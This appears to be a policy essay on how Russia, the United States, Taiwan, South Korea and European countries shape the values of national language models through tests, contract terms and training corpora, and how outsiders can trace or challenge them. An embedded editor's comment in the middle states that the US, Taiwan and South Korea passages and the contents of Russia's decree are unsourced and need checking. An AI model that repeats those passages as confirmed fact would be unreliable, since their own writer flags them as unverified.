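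The values come from a presidential decree of November 2022, which lists 17, including life, dignity, human rights, mercy, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families, collectivism, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The decree does not rank them, and they can conflict. If a user asks whether a conscript who believes a war is wrong should refuse to serve, dignity and human rights could support one answer and service to the Fatherland another. Whoever writes the test's reference answers would have to choose between them.

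AEB criticised the earlier draft for including these values and singled out phrases such as "high moral ideals", according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. Companies have good reason to worry about such phrases, because compliance with them is harder to verify than whether a server is in Russia. Two honest examiners could disagree about whether an answer on divorce puts the spiritual above the material.

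### The proposed Russian test

The digital ministry drafted its detailed rules with industry representatives and released them for public discussion in late November, the technology site CNews (2026) reported. The independent channel TV Rain (2026) found among them a draft that assigns the values check, with federal funding, to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

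A developer would have to disclose the model's architecture and parameter count, prove that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API. The institute would then put test questions to the model and compare the answers with reference data, partly using other neural networks as judges. TV Rain's description of the draft mentions no inspection of the training corpus.

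An examiner who works through a programming interface sees only the system's answers, so can't tell whether the developer passed by changing the corpus, fine-tuning the model on suitable dialogues, or adding a filter that catches sensitive questions. A filter is the cheapest option and changes nothing in the model. The institute also can't be sure that ordinary users get the same version unless it repeats the test on the public service.

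The draft says that test questions should be updated and published no more than once a year. Publication would let outsiders put the same questions to any model, but a developer could also train its model on last year's questions and do well on any that return. The press office of Yandex, one of Russia's two main developers, told RIA Novosti (2026) in August that the company wants the contents of the test to be open. Yandex denied a report in the newspaper Kommersant that it had presented the government with a concept for the test. Presenting one would have given the company a role in designing a test of its own models.

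Using neural networks as judges saves labour, but their judgments need checking. Waight and colleagues compared their automatic judges with nine people on the fairly simple question of which of two answers was more favourable to a government. Judging whether an answer conforms to "collectivism" is harder. The institute could publish how often its judges agree with people and with one another.

Giving the test to ChatGPT and DeepSeek would be a good way to check what it measures. If both passed easily, the test would be measuring ordinary politeness and caution rather than anything specifically Russian. It would be measuring loyalty to government policy if both failed only the questions about the war in Ukraine. No results exist yet because the procedure is still a draft.

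### Neutrality in American federal contracts

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It binds federal agencies and affects companies only through their contracts with those agencies. The order says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means giving accurate answers to factual questions and admitting uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's examples of failures include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's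 founders.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04 on how agencies should put the principles into contracts. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model, its data or the system around it, and give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including information about training and system prompts, but the order discourages them from demanding a model's parameters.

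These requirements do not prescribe a training corpus. A vendor does not have to add conservative newspapers or remove liberal ones, and it can quickly resolve a complaint about a slanted answer by rewriting the system prompt. The data summary is the requirement closest to the training text, and its purpose is to inform the buyer. The policy may still affect models used outside the government, because a company that sells one model to everybody has little reason to maintain a separate neutral one for civil servants.

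Neutrality is also hard to define. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and gives no example from the right, so critics can fairly say that the order is itself partisan while forbidding vendors to be. Supporters can reply that the rule as written covers all partisan judgments, and that a later administration could enforce it against a model with the opposite slant. Neither the order nor the memorandum sets a common test with a passing score, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model.

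### Public data and domestic models in Taiwan and South Korea

In October 2023 a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a small experimental language model that named Xi Jinping as the country's leader and 1 October, the national day of the People's Republic of China, as its national day. The academy withdrew the model within days. The developer had used training data from mainland China, with the simplified characters converted by software to the traditional ones used in Taiwan, which left the facts and point of view unchanged.

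The Taiwanese government's science council launched the TAIDE project in 2023 to give local developers a model that reflects Taiwan's language and culture, partly out of concern about Chinese-language models trained mainly on mainland text. The first public version, released in April 2024, was built on Meta's Llama 2, and later versions were built on Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. The team continued pretraining these models on traditional Chinese text that included court judgments, parliamentary records, the education ministry's dictionaries and reports from the Central News Agency. Anyone can download the models under licence terms that come partly from the American base models.

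These sources are largely official or semi-official, as in Norway and in Common Corpus, because a government can most easily license its own text. The parliamentary records at least include the opposition's speeches. Private companies are free to use, adapt or ignore TAIDE.

In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build domestic foundation models with public support, including access to processors and data. It planned to eliminate teams in successive rounds, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud had used a ready-made image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry decided that its model was not independent enough. This independence rule covered the origin of a model's components, not its knowledge of Korean history.

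### What outsiders can check

The difference between regulating inputs, regulating outputs and supplying data is easiest to see in a single example. Suppose a government dislikes critical accounts of a famine that an earlier government was responsible for.

With a rule on inputs, as in China, developers delete critical accounts of the famine before training. The model may then learn very little about the famine, and a later developer has to find the deleted text again. With a rule on outputs, as Russia proposes, developers can leave the corpus unchanged and write a few dozen sample answers in the approved tone. The model still learns from the critical accounts, and a user who rephrases the question may get them. If the government only supplies data, it can offer its archive's papers on the famine, and each developer decides whether to use them and which other sources to include.

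| Country | Main instrument | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Test of answers for models that seek official status | The answers, and the questions once published |
| United States | Contract terms on answers | The answers of models on public sale, but not necessarily vendors' documents |
| Taiwan | Official text, and models trained on it | The named sources and the downloadable models |
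| South Korea | Processors, data and a rule on origin | The components of models that developers release |

Rules on outputs are the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone who can use a model can question it. A journalist in Riga could ask a Russian chatbot Russia's published questions and print the replies. But this check covers only the subjects people ask about, and it does not show why the model answered as it did.

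A rule on inputs, by contrast, could settle whether the training data caused a model's values, but only for someone who can search the corpus, which companies rarely allow. Russia's law might give its officials this access, because it requires the developer of a sovereign model to be able to repeat the whole training process. The developer must therefore keep the data, or at least an exact means of rebuilding them, and an inspector could ask to see them. The requirement does not oblige the developer to make the data public.

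Outsiders can often read every document a government supplies for training and still not know how the documents affected a model. They would also need to know whether developers used the text, how often they repeated it and what they did in post-training. Of the four countries, Taiwan is the easiest place to study these effects because TAIDE's developers started from downloadable foreign models. A researcher could ask TAIDE and its base model the same questions about Taiwan's status and compare the answers, although any differences could come from the project's post-training as well as its corpus.

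### Can a small national corpus offset a foreign base model?

Many national models are built on foreign ones, which has prompted the objection that the whole effort is futile. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that almost all of Russia's major AI systems rest on foreign models, and that the law inadvertently admits this. The law firm Denuo gives Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of the open models that businesses build on. A "national" model certified for Russian values could therefore start as a Chinese model trained to suit another government. The problem may be less severe for Russia, since Meduza reports that a source in the IT market told the news outlet RBC that Sberbank's model meets the criteria for a sovereign one.

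The objection rests on a simple comparison of sizes. Suppose a foreign company has pretrained a model on 10 trillion tokens and a government adds 40 billion tokens of its own:

40 billion ÷ 10.04 trillion ≈ 0.4%

It seems unlikely that 0.4% of the text could change the outlook that a model acquired from the other 99.6%.

The reply is that the share of the whole corpus is the wrong figure, for the reason given in the first section's worked example: a model's answer depends mostly on the text about the subject. Assume that only one token in 100,000 of the foreign corpus concerns this country's politics. That is 100 million tokens. If 2% of the national corpus does, that is 800 million, and the national text supplies most of what the model has read on the subject:

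800 ÷ (800 + 100) ≈ 89%

The national text also comes last, which gives it extra influence, as the scripted news probably had in the Llama 2 experiment.

For a small country's parliament, border or wartime history, the reply is convincing. It works much less well for general attitudes. Text about family, religion, money and duty is everywhere on the web. If it makes up 1% of the foreign corpus and 5% of the national one, the foreign model brings 100 billion tokens on these subjects and the government adds 2 billion:

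2 ÷ (2 + 100) ≈ 2%

Most of the values in Russia's decree are of this general kind. A Russian corpus of this size could teach a foreign model much about the siege of Leningrad but little about whether the spiritual comes before the material. A developer who needs a certificate will probably address that question in post-training, where a few thousand sample answers can have a large effect. This may be one reason a test of answers suits the Russian government better than a rule about data, since a test doesn't require the country to produce trillions of tokens.

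But post-training can miss questions that nobody anticipated, as the foreign adaptations of Qwen and DeepSeek showed. A Russian developer who starts from Qwen will check its answers about Crimea but may not think to check those about the Ussuri, the border river where Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in 1969.

South Korea's rule on origin and Russia's sovereign category both address this problem by excluding foreign models. A developer that trains a model from scratch doesn't inherit a foreign company's decisions about what to refuse or how to describe a border, but it still has to find trillions of tokens of text. Japan's LLM-jp-4 and Europe's Prelude were both trained from scratch, mostly on English text.

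<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: (1) The naming instructions for S1, S2, S3, S4, S11 and S14 all gave "City-Yuwa", which is the Japanese law firm cited in the China section. I named the real publishers instead (CNews, TV Rain, RIA Novosti, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, State Duma, BFM.ru); please correct the labels. (2) The pages covered only Russia. The passages on the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, the contents of Russia's 2022 decree on values, and the remark about blocked sites come from my general knowledge. They carry no markers, may miss changes during 2026, and need checking against the official texts before publication. I left out Taiwan's separate government corpus, the details of South Korea's public data and any cultural selection criteria for lack of a source. -->

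## Who is responsible for the values in a national corpus

Several organisations, often in more than one country, usually make the decisions that shape a national model, so each can blame another when the model gives a slanted answer. A ministry funds the work and sets its aim. A curator, such as a library or research institute, collects and filters the text, and rights holders allow or refuse its use. A developer sets the data mixture and does the post-training. A deployer, such as a school or government office, offers the model to users, often adding its own instructions and documents.

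A fair rule is that each party is responsible for what it could have changed. If the corpus contains only one side's account of an event, the curator is the first party to question. The developer is mostly responsible for the model's tone and refusals, and the deployer for its choice of model and the documents it supplies. The ministry is responsible for the aim of the corpus and for whom it appointed. One body can have several of these roles. Norway's national library, for example, both curates a corpus and builds models from it.

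### Four tests

Accountability for a corpus depends on whether the choice of what goes into it is recorded, whether outsiders can see that choice, whether someone can challenge it, and whether someone must answer for it. A recorded choice has a written rule and a named body behind it. Outsiders can see the choice if they can read the rule and, ideally, the text it let through. A challenge requires a procedure that can lead to a change in the corpus or the model, so a general right to send letters is not enough. Someone must answer for the choice if a named body has to give reasons and a regulator, court or parliament can overrule that body.

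| | Is the choice recorded? | Can outsiders see it? | Can someone challenge it? | Must someone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Companies should log every document's source | The rules, but not the keyword lists or most corpora | Users can report unlawful services | Companies, to the regulator |
| Japan | Yes for LLM-jp, only in outline for NICT | LLM-jp's data, but not NICT's pages | No known procedure | Ministries, to the Cabinet |
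| Norway | Yes, with word counts and a log of deletions | State text, but not the newspapers | Publishers can remove articles | The library, to the culture ministry |
| EU | Yes, in technical documentation | A summary, or everything for a few open models | Rights holders, on copyright | Developers, to the AI Office |
| Switzerland | Yes, down to the filter settings | Nearly everything | Requests about privacy and copyright | Developers, to the AI Office, on disclosure |

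China does fairly well on records and answers, but these benefit the regulator. Article 15 of the 2023 Measures requires companies to run a complaints channel, and Article 18 lets users report a service that breaks the rules. But a user who complains that a model leaves out criticism of the government is asking for text that the data standards require companies to remove.

The EU also gives officials more information than it gives the public. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers make their technical documentation available to authorities and to companies that build on the model, while the public gets a summary of the training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the summary's purpose as helping people exercise their rights, especially over intellectual property and personal data.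 But a community whose history is missing from a corpus has no copyright in the missing text. None of the five systems seems to have a procedure for a reader whose only complaint is that a corpus is one-sided.

### One answer in three countries

In the twentieth century, authorities in Norway, Switzerland and Poland pressured Romani or other travelling families to settle. Suppose a woman from such a family asks a publicly funded model about this policy, and the model gives the officials' reasons, such as schooling and public health, but leaves out the families' own accounts.

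If she lives in Norway and the model is Borealis 2, she can look up how many words each source contributed to its corpus and download the text of the state websites. She can't read the licensed newspapers or, as of June, look up their titles. She also can't inspect the training data of the underlying model, because Google, which built it, does not publish that data. She can write to the library or request documents under the freedom of information law. But the newspaper agreement gives publishers the power to delete articles, and deletion wouldn't help her because she wants text added. The library could add interviews with the families, but this would improve only later models.

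She could learn much more in Switzerland. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives a contact e-mail address and names the main datasets behind Apertus 1.5, which was released in July and has 17 trillion tokens of training text. The developers bought no licensed text. They have published the code that prepared the first version's text and have promised to publish the code for the new one. A researcher could therefore search the corpus for the families' organisations, then check whether the toxicity filter had removed accounts of abuse. This would need a university's computers, since the text fills about 70 terabytes.

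Even there, the institute ticked the boxes for crawlers and synthetic text without adding details. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, criticised the missing information on crawlers. On the first version's page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the developers invite requests to remove personal information or copyrighted content, but this does not cover complaints about missing history.

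Anyone tracing a fault in Apertus to its post-training would find a written Swiss charter, but also the influence of a Chinese company's model. For the first version, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to decide which questions were controversial and to score candidate answers from 1 to 9 against the charter. Its sorting of the questions matched 73% of a set of human labels.

Poland gives her the most direct route to an elected politician, because the digital ministry itself provides a family of models called PLLuM. The ministry lists its street address and telephone number in *Wzór publicznego streszczenia treści treningowych dla modeli AI ogólnego przeznaczenia* (2026), the summary that the AI Act requires. It says there that it clearly increased the share of only one kind of text, official documents. It gathered them from government sites and public information bulletins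 between March and November 2025. Their increased share is a plausible reason for the answer's official slant.

She cannot find out how large the official share is. The ministry in Warsaw discloses that it licensed some text but doesn't name the publishers, which the template allows. It also used China's DeepSeek-V3 and a model from the French company Mistral to write synthetic text, and could not establish that either developer had published a summary. The models themselves are adapted from ones made by Mistral and the American companies Google and Meta.

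Her complaint would also go to the body that chose to add the official text. According to the think tank interface, the same ministry helped design Poland's new AI supervisor and originally wanted a fully independent agency. That supervisor could do little for her, since the AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules on training summaries and cannot object to a slant.

Comparing a chatbot with its version from before post-training would help to narrow down why it omits the families' experiences. The developers of Apertus and PLLuM release such versions. If the earlier version readily writes about those experiences and the chatbot never mentions them, post-training is the likelier cause. If neither version can describe them, the corpus probably lacks accounts of them.

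### Why one answer is hard to trace

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a trained model's parameters do not link back to its training data by default. Each document slightly changes a vast set of numbers, later documents change them again, and the finished model holds only the combined result.

In principle, a developer could measure a document's influence by training the model again without it and comparing the answers. For a corpus of three billion documents, that would take three billion training runs. Influence functions are formulas that estimate the result without any retraining:

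influence of a document on an answer = gradient of the answer × inverse of the curvature × gradient of the document

A gradient is a list of the changes to the parameters that would make a piece of text more or less likely. If the document and the answer have similar gradients, the score is high. The curvature term, which corrects for how sensitive the model is to each combination of changes, is far too large to calculate for a big model, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would improve the model, which is rarely true.

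In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether these estimates find the right text. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that should teach a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the model trained on the full text learned it, the removed sentences were evidently responsible, and a good method should rank them near the top.

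The influence-scoring methods did well on some grammar and poorly on facts. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For facts, the best result was 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the sentences that a common method ranked highest mostly mentioned one half of a fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such scores could lead to "unwarranted blame". A newspaper blamed for a model's prejudice because of an influence score would have good grounds to object.

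These models were tiny, and larger ones may be easier to trace. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the gap between the passages that influence an answer and those that state the fact narrows as models get larger.

### Why removing documents may not help

The same experiment shows that a model can work out many facts from indirect evidence. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported well. The team then removed the sentences linking the two halves of each fact and trained a new model from scratch, which failed on only 261 of those facts. It presumably guessed the rest from related text, and the multiple-choice format made guessing easier.

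Slant may be spread across even more documents than facts are. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment on toxic language in a small model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Deleting half of the corpus reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting text. Suppressing particular words and their surroundings during training worked much better, but that method requires retraining the model.

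Retraining a large model for one complaint is unrealistic, and people who have already downloaded the old version will keep it. Developers can instead train the model to suppress what it learned, which researchers call unlearning. Matlin and colleagues point out that suppressed behaviour can return when the model is later trained on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. For the woman in the example, adding the families' accounts through continued pretraining would be cheaper and suit her complaint better. A deployer could act even sooner by giving the model a good history of the subject before it answers.

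### Tools for fully open models

Researchers can now search a complete training corpus within seconds, if the developer has released it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train a version of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The tool finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and answer as a whole. The main steps took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

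Liu and colleagues caution that a match between an answer and a training document does not show that the document caused the answer. The tool could reveal that a phrase about "the good of the children" also occurs in an old ministry report, but not what the answer left out, because an omission has no words to match. Still, a citizen could use it without statistical training. The developers say it works for any model whose provider has the full training data, so the Swiss team could offer it for Apertus.

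Other tools, such as Bergson and *dattri-LLM* (2026), are software libraries that specialists use to calculate influence scores. Sindlinger's team used Bergson for its experiments. *DebugLM* (2026) instead trains the model itself to name the dataset behind an answer when a user switches on a special mode. The paper describes tracking single documents as too resource-intensive and a poor fit with how models learn. A label such as "state websites" or "licensed newspapers" would often be enough for a citizen, but the model learns to produce these labels the same way it learns everything else, so they can be wrong.

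None of these tools can yet prove that a particular article caused a particular output. The effect of a group of documents is easier to establish, though Matlin and colleagues stress that it is not the sum of the documents' individual scores. The Polish ministry could measure the effect of its official text directly by training the model with and without it.

### Should the state choose the text?

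People who defend publicly built models often compare them to other public services. In EPFL's announcement of Apertus, Joshua Tan, who leads a project that runs such models for the public, says AI can be "a form of public infrastructure like highways, water, or electricity". *AI-Ready Public Corpora* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) makes a similar argument from public finance, reasoning that officials produce much of the text in taxpayer-funded work, so citizens have in effect already paid for it and the government holds it in trust for them. Brygfjeld, arguing for a Norwegian model, adds that a country may not want to depend completely on distant companies.

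Disclosure records give the defenders some support. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had not published any meaningful summaries of their training data. A year later, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index that grades such summaries for transparency and usefulness, listed 80 but found none for 46 models that seemed to need one.

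| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Public (Switzerland) | A | A+ |
| PLLuM-12B | Public (Poland) | B+ | C+ |
| Pleias 1.0 | Private (France) | A | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private (United States) | C+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Private (China) | D+ | D+ |

The two public models do better than those of the big companies, but so do the models of Pleias, a small private firm that trains on openly licensed text. Willingness to publish the corpus seems to matter more than who owns the model. The grades also don't measure whether a corpus is balanced, so a ministry could earn an A by disclosing that its corpus consists of its own press releases.

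Kayser-Bril writes that governments usually intervene in language for their own ends, including control of the population, and gives the example of Moscow imposing the Cyrillic alphabet on the languages of the Soviet Union in the 1930s. He stops short of opposing state-funded corpora. Hoffman criticizes China's dataset plan more directly, arguing that the government has built political control into the definition of quality. *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026), published by the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, warns that nationally approved datasets would become "ideological data silos" and perpetuate prejudices about other countries.

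A national corpus is more like a public broadcaster than a motorway because, as critics worry, it can influence what a model tells people about the government that paid for it. Governments fund many public broadcasters, and whether their news can be trusted depends largely on whether a minister can tell the editor what to leave out.

Elections are also a weaker safeguard than the defenders suggest. An elected government answers to the majority, which may be content with a one-sided account of a small minority's past. Companies are no better, because a small minority is also a small market. The woman in the example would get more help from a court, an ombudsman or a curator with a duty to reply than from the next election.

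A lack of curation also harms small languages. Kayser-Bril describes how enthusiasts filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with gibberish from poor translation tools, in a language with very few other texts for a model to learn from. Nobody was accountable for the result. The case for public money is therefore strong where a language has little good text, but the case for letting a ministry select that text is much weaker, especially when the text is about the ministry's own conduct.

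### The Fudan framework

Zheng and Yang, both at Fudan University in Shanghai, define a corpus as public if it serves the public interest and if public bodies lead its construction with public money but let others take part. By this definition, a company's corpus does not become public just because it contains government data, and a ministry's corpus is not public if only the ministry can use it.

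The framework has a technical half and a public half. The technical half asks whether developers can find, obtain, process, learn from and trust the data. The public half has four criteria:

- **Openness:** the public can see who decided, by what standards, with whose money and with what results.
- **Inclusiveness:** access is fair, including for disadvantaged groups, and no department or company captures the benefit.
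- **Co-creation:** companies, researchers and citizens help build and supervise the corpus, and users' feedback improves it.
- **Legitimacy:** the content respects the law, ethics and social values, and curators guard against prejudice and hate speech.

Openness here applies to the process, so the framework can be used for licensed newspapers whose text stays closed. Norway's library would do fairly well under the framework if it published the list of titles. The WanJuan corpora would do well on inclusiveness, since anyone may download and adapt the Silk Road release, but less well on openness, because the laboratory keeps its list of sensitive words secret.

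Legitimacy is the most troublesome criterion. If the law forbids text that harms the nation's image, the rule that should keep out slurs against a minority could also keep out the minority's account of how the state treated it. Zheng and Yang do not say who should settle such a conflict. They also criticize existing standards for mostly filtering out bad content and doing too little to guide values actively, but active guidance would give the curator more power over those values. They want the public to supervise but propose no complaint procedure and no duty to reply. They call the framework preliminary and recommend case studies to develop it.

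### Proposals for reform

Publishing the selection criteria is the easiest reform, and would help most where curators describe their filters only in terms of quality. NICT could release the instructions it gave to the workers who labelled its web pages. The Polish ministry's sentence about official documents shows that even a short disclosure can be informative, though adding a percentage would make it much more useful. Governments that filter for political reasons will refuse, because a published list of forbidden words would reveal what they are hiding.

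Independent curators could resist a minister's requests, but they may also feel free to ignore complaints. A sensible compromise is to protect the curator's choice of texts and regulate its procedures. The ministry would set a budget for several years and publish every instruction, and the curator would have to answer complaints with reasons by a deadline. Norway's system partly fits this model, with written instructions but only short-term money for newspapers.

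Giving minorities a say would address the woman's complaint most directly, but they do not always want more of their text included. Kayser-Bril reports fears that a model fluent in Romani could help the police eavesdrop on Roma. A curator should therefore ask a community whether it wants its language and stories in a corpus before collecting them. A seat on the body that selects texts would give the community a continuing say, including the power to refuse.

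General public consultation is a poor substitute. Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked 163 Swiss residents about the eleven principles in their charter and found 97.3% agreement on average, leaving out neutral answers. Few people would object to principles such as "Preventing Harm". Disagreement starts when someone has to apply them to a particular history, and a minority that makes up 0.5% of the population would on average have less than one member in such a sample:

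163 × 0.005 ≈ 0.8

Giving a values test to two otherwise identical models, one trained on the old corpus and one on the new, would show what a change to the corpus does. More questions would make the result more reliable, because a rise in one-sided answers from 30% to 36% could be chance with 400 questions per model but is very unlikely to be chance with 1,000. Repeating the training would also help, since two runs on the same text can differ a little.

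The results depend on who writes the questions. A ministry might ask whether the model can explain the settlement policy correctly, and the officials' version would pass. The families would ask what happened to the people who refused to settle. A fair test would include both questions, and the developer would publish the answers with the scores so that readers could judge them.
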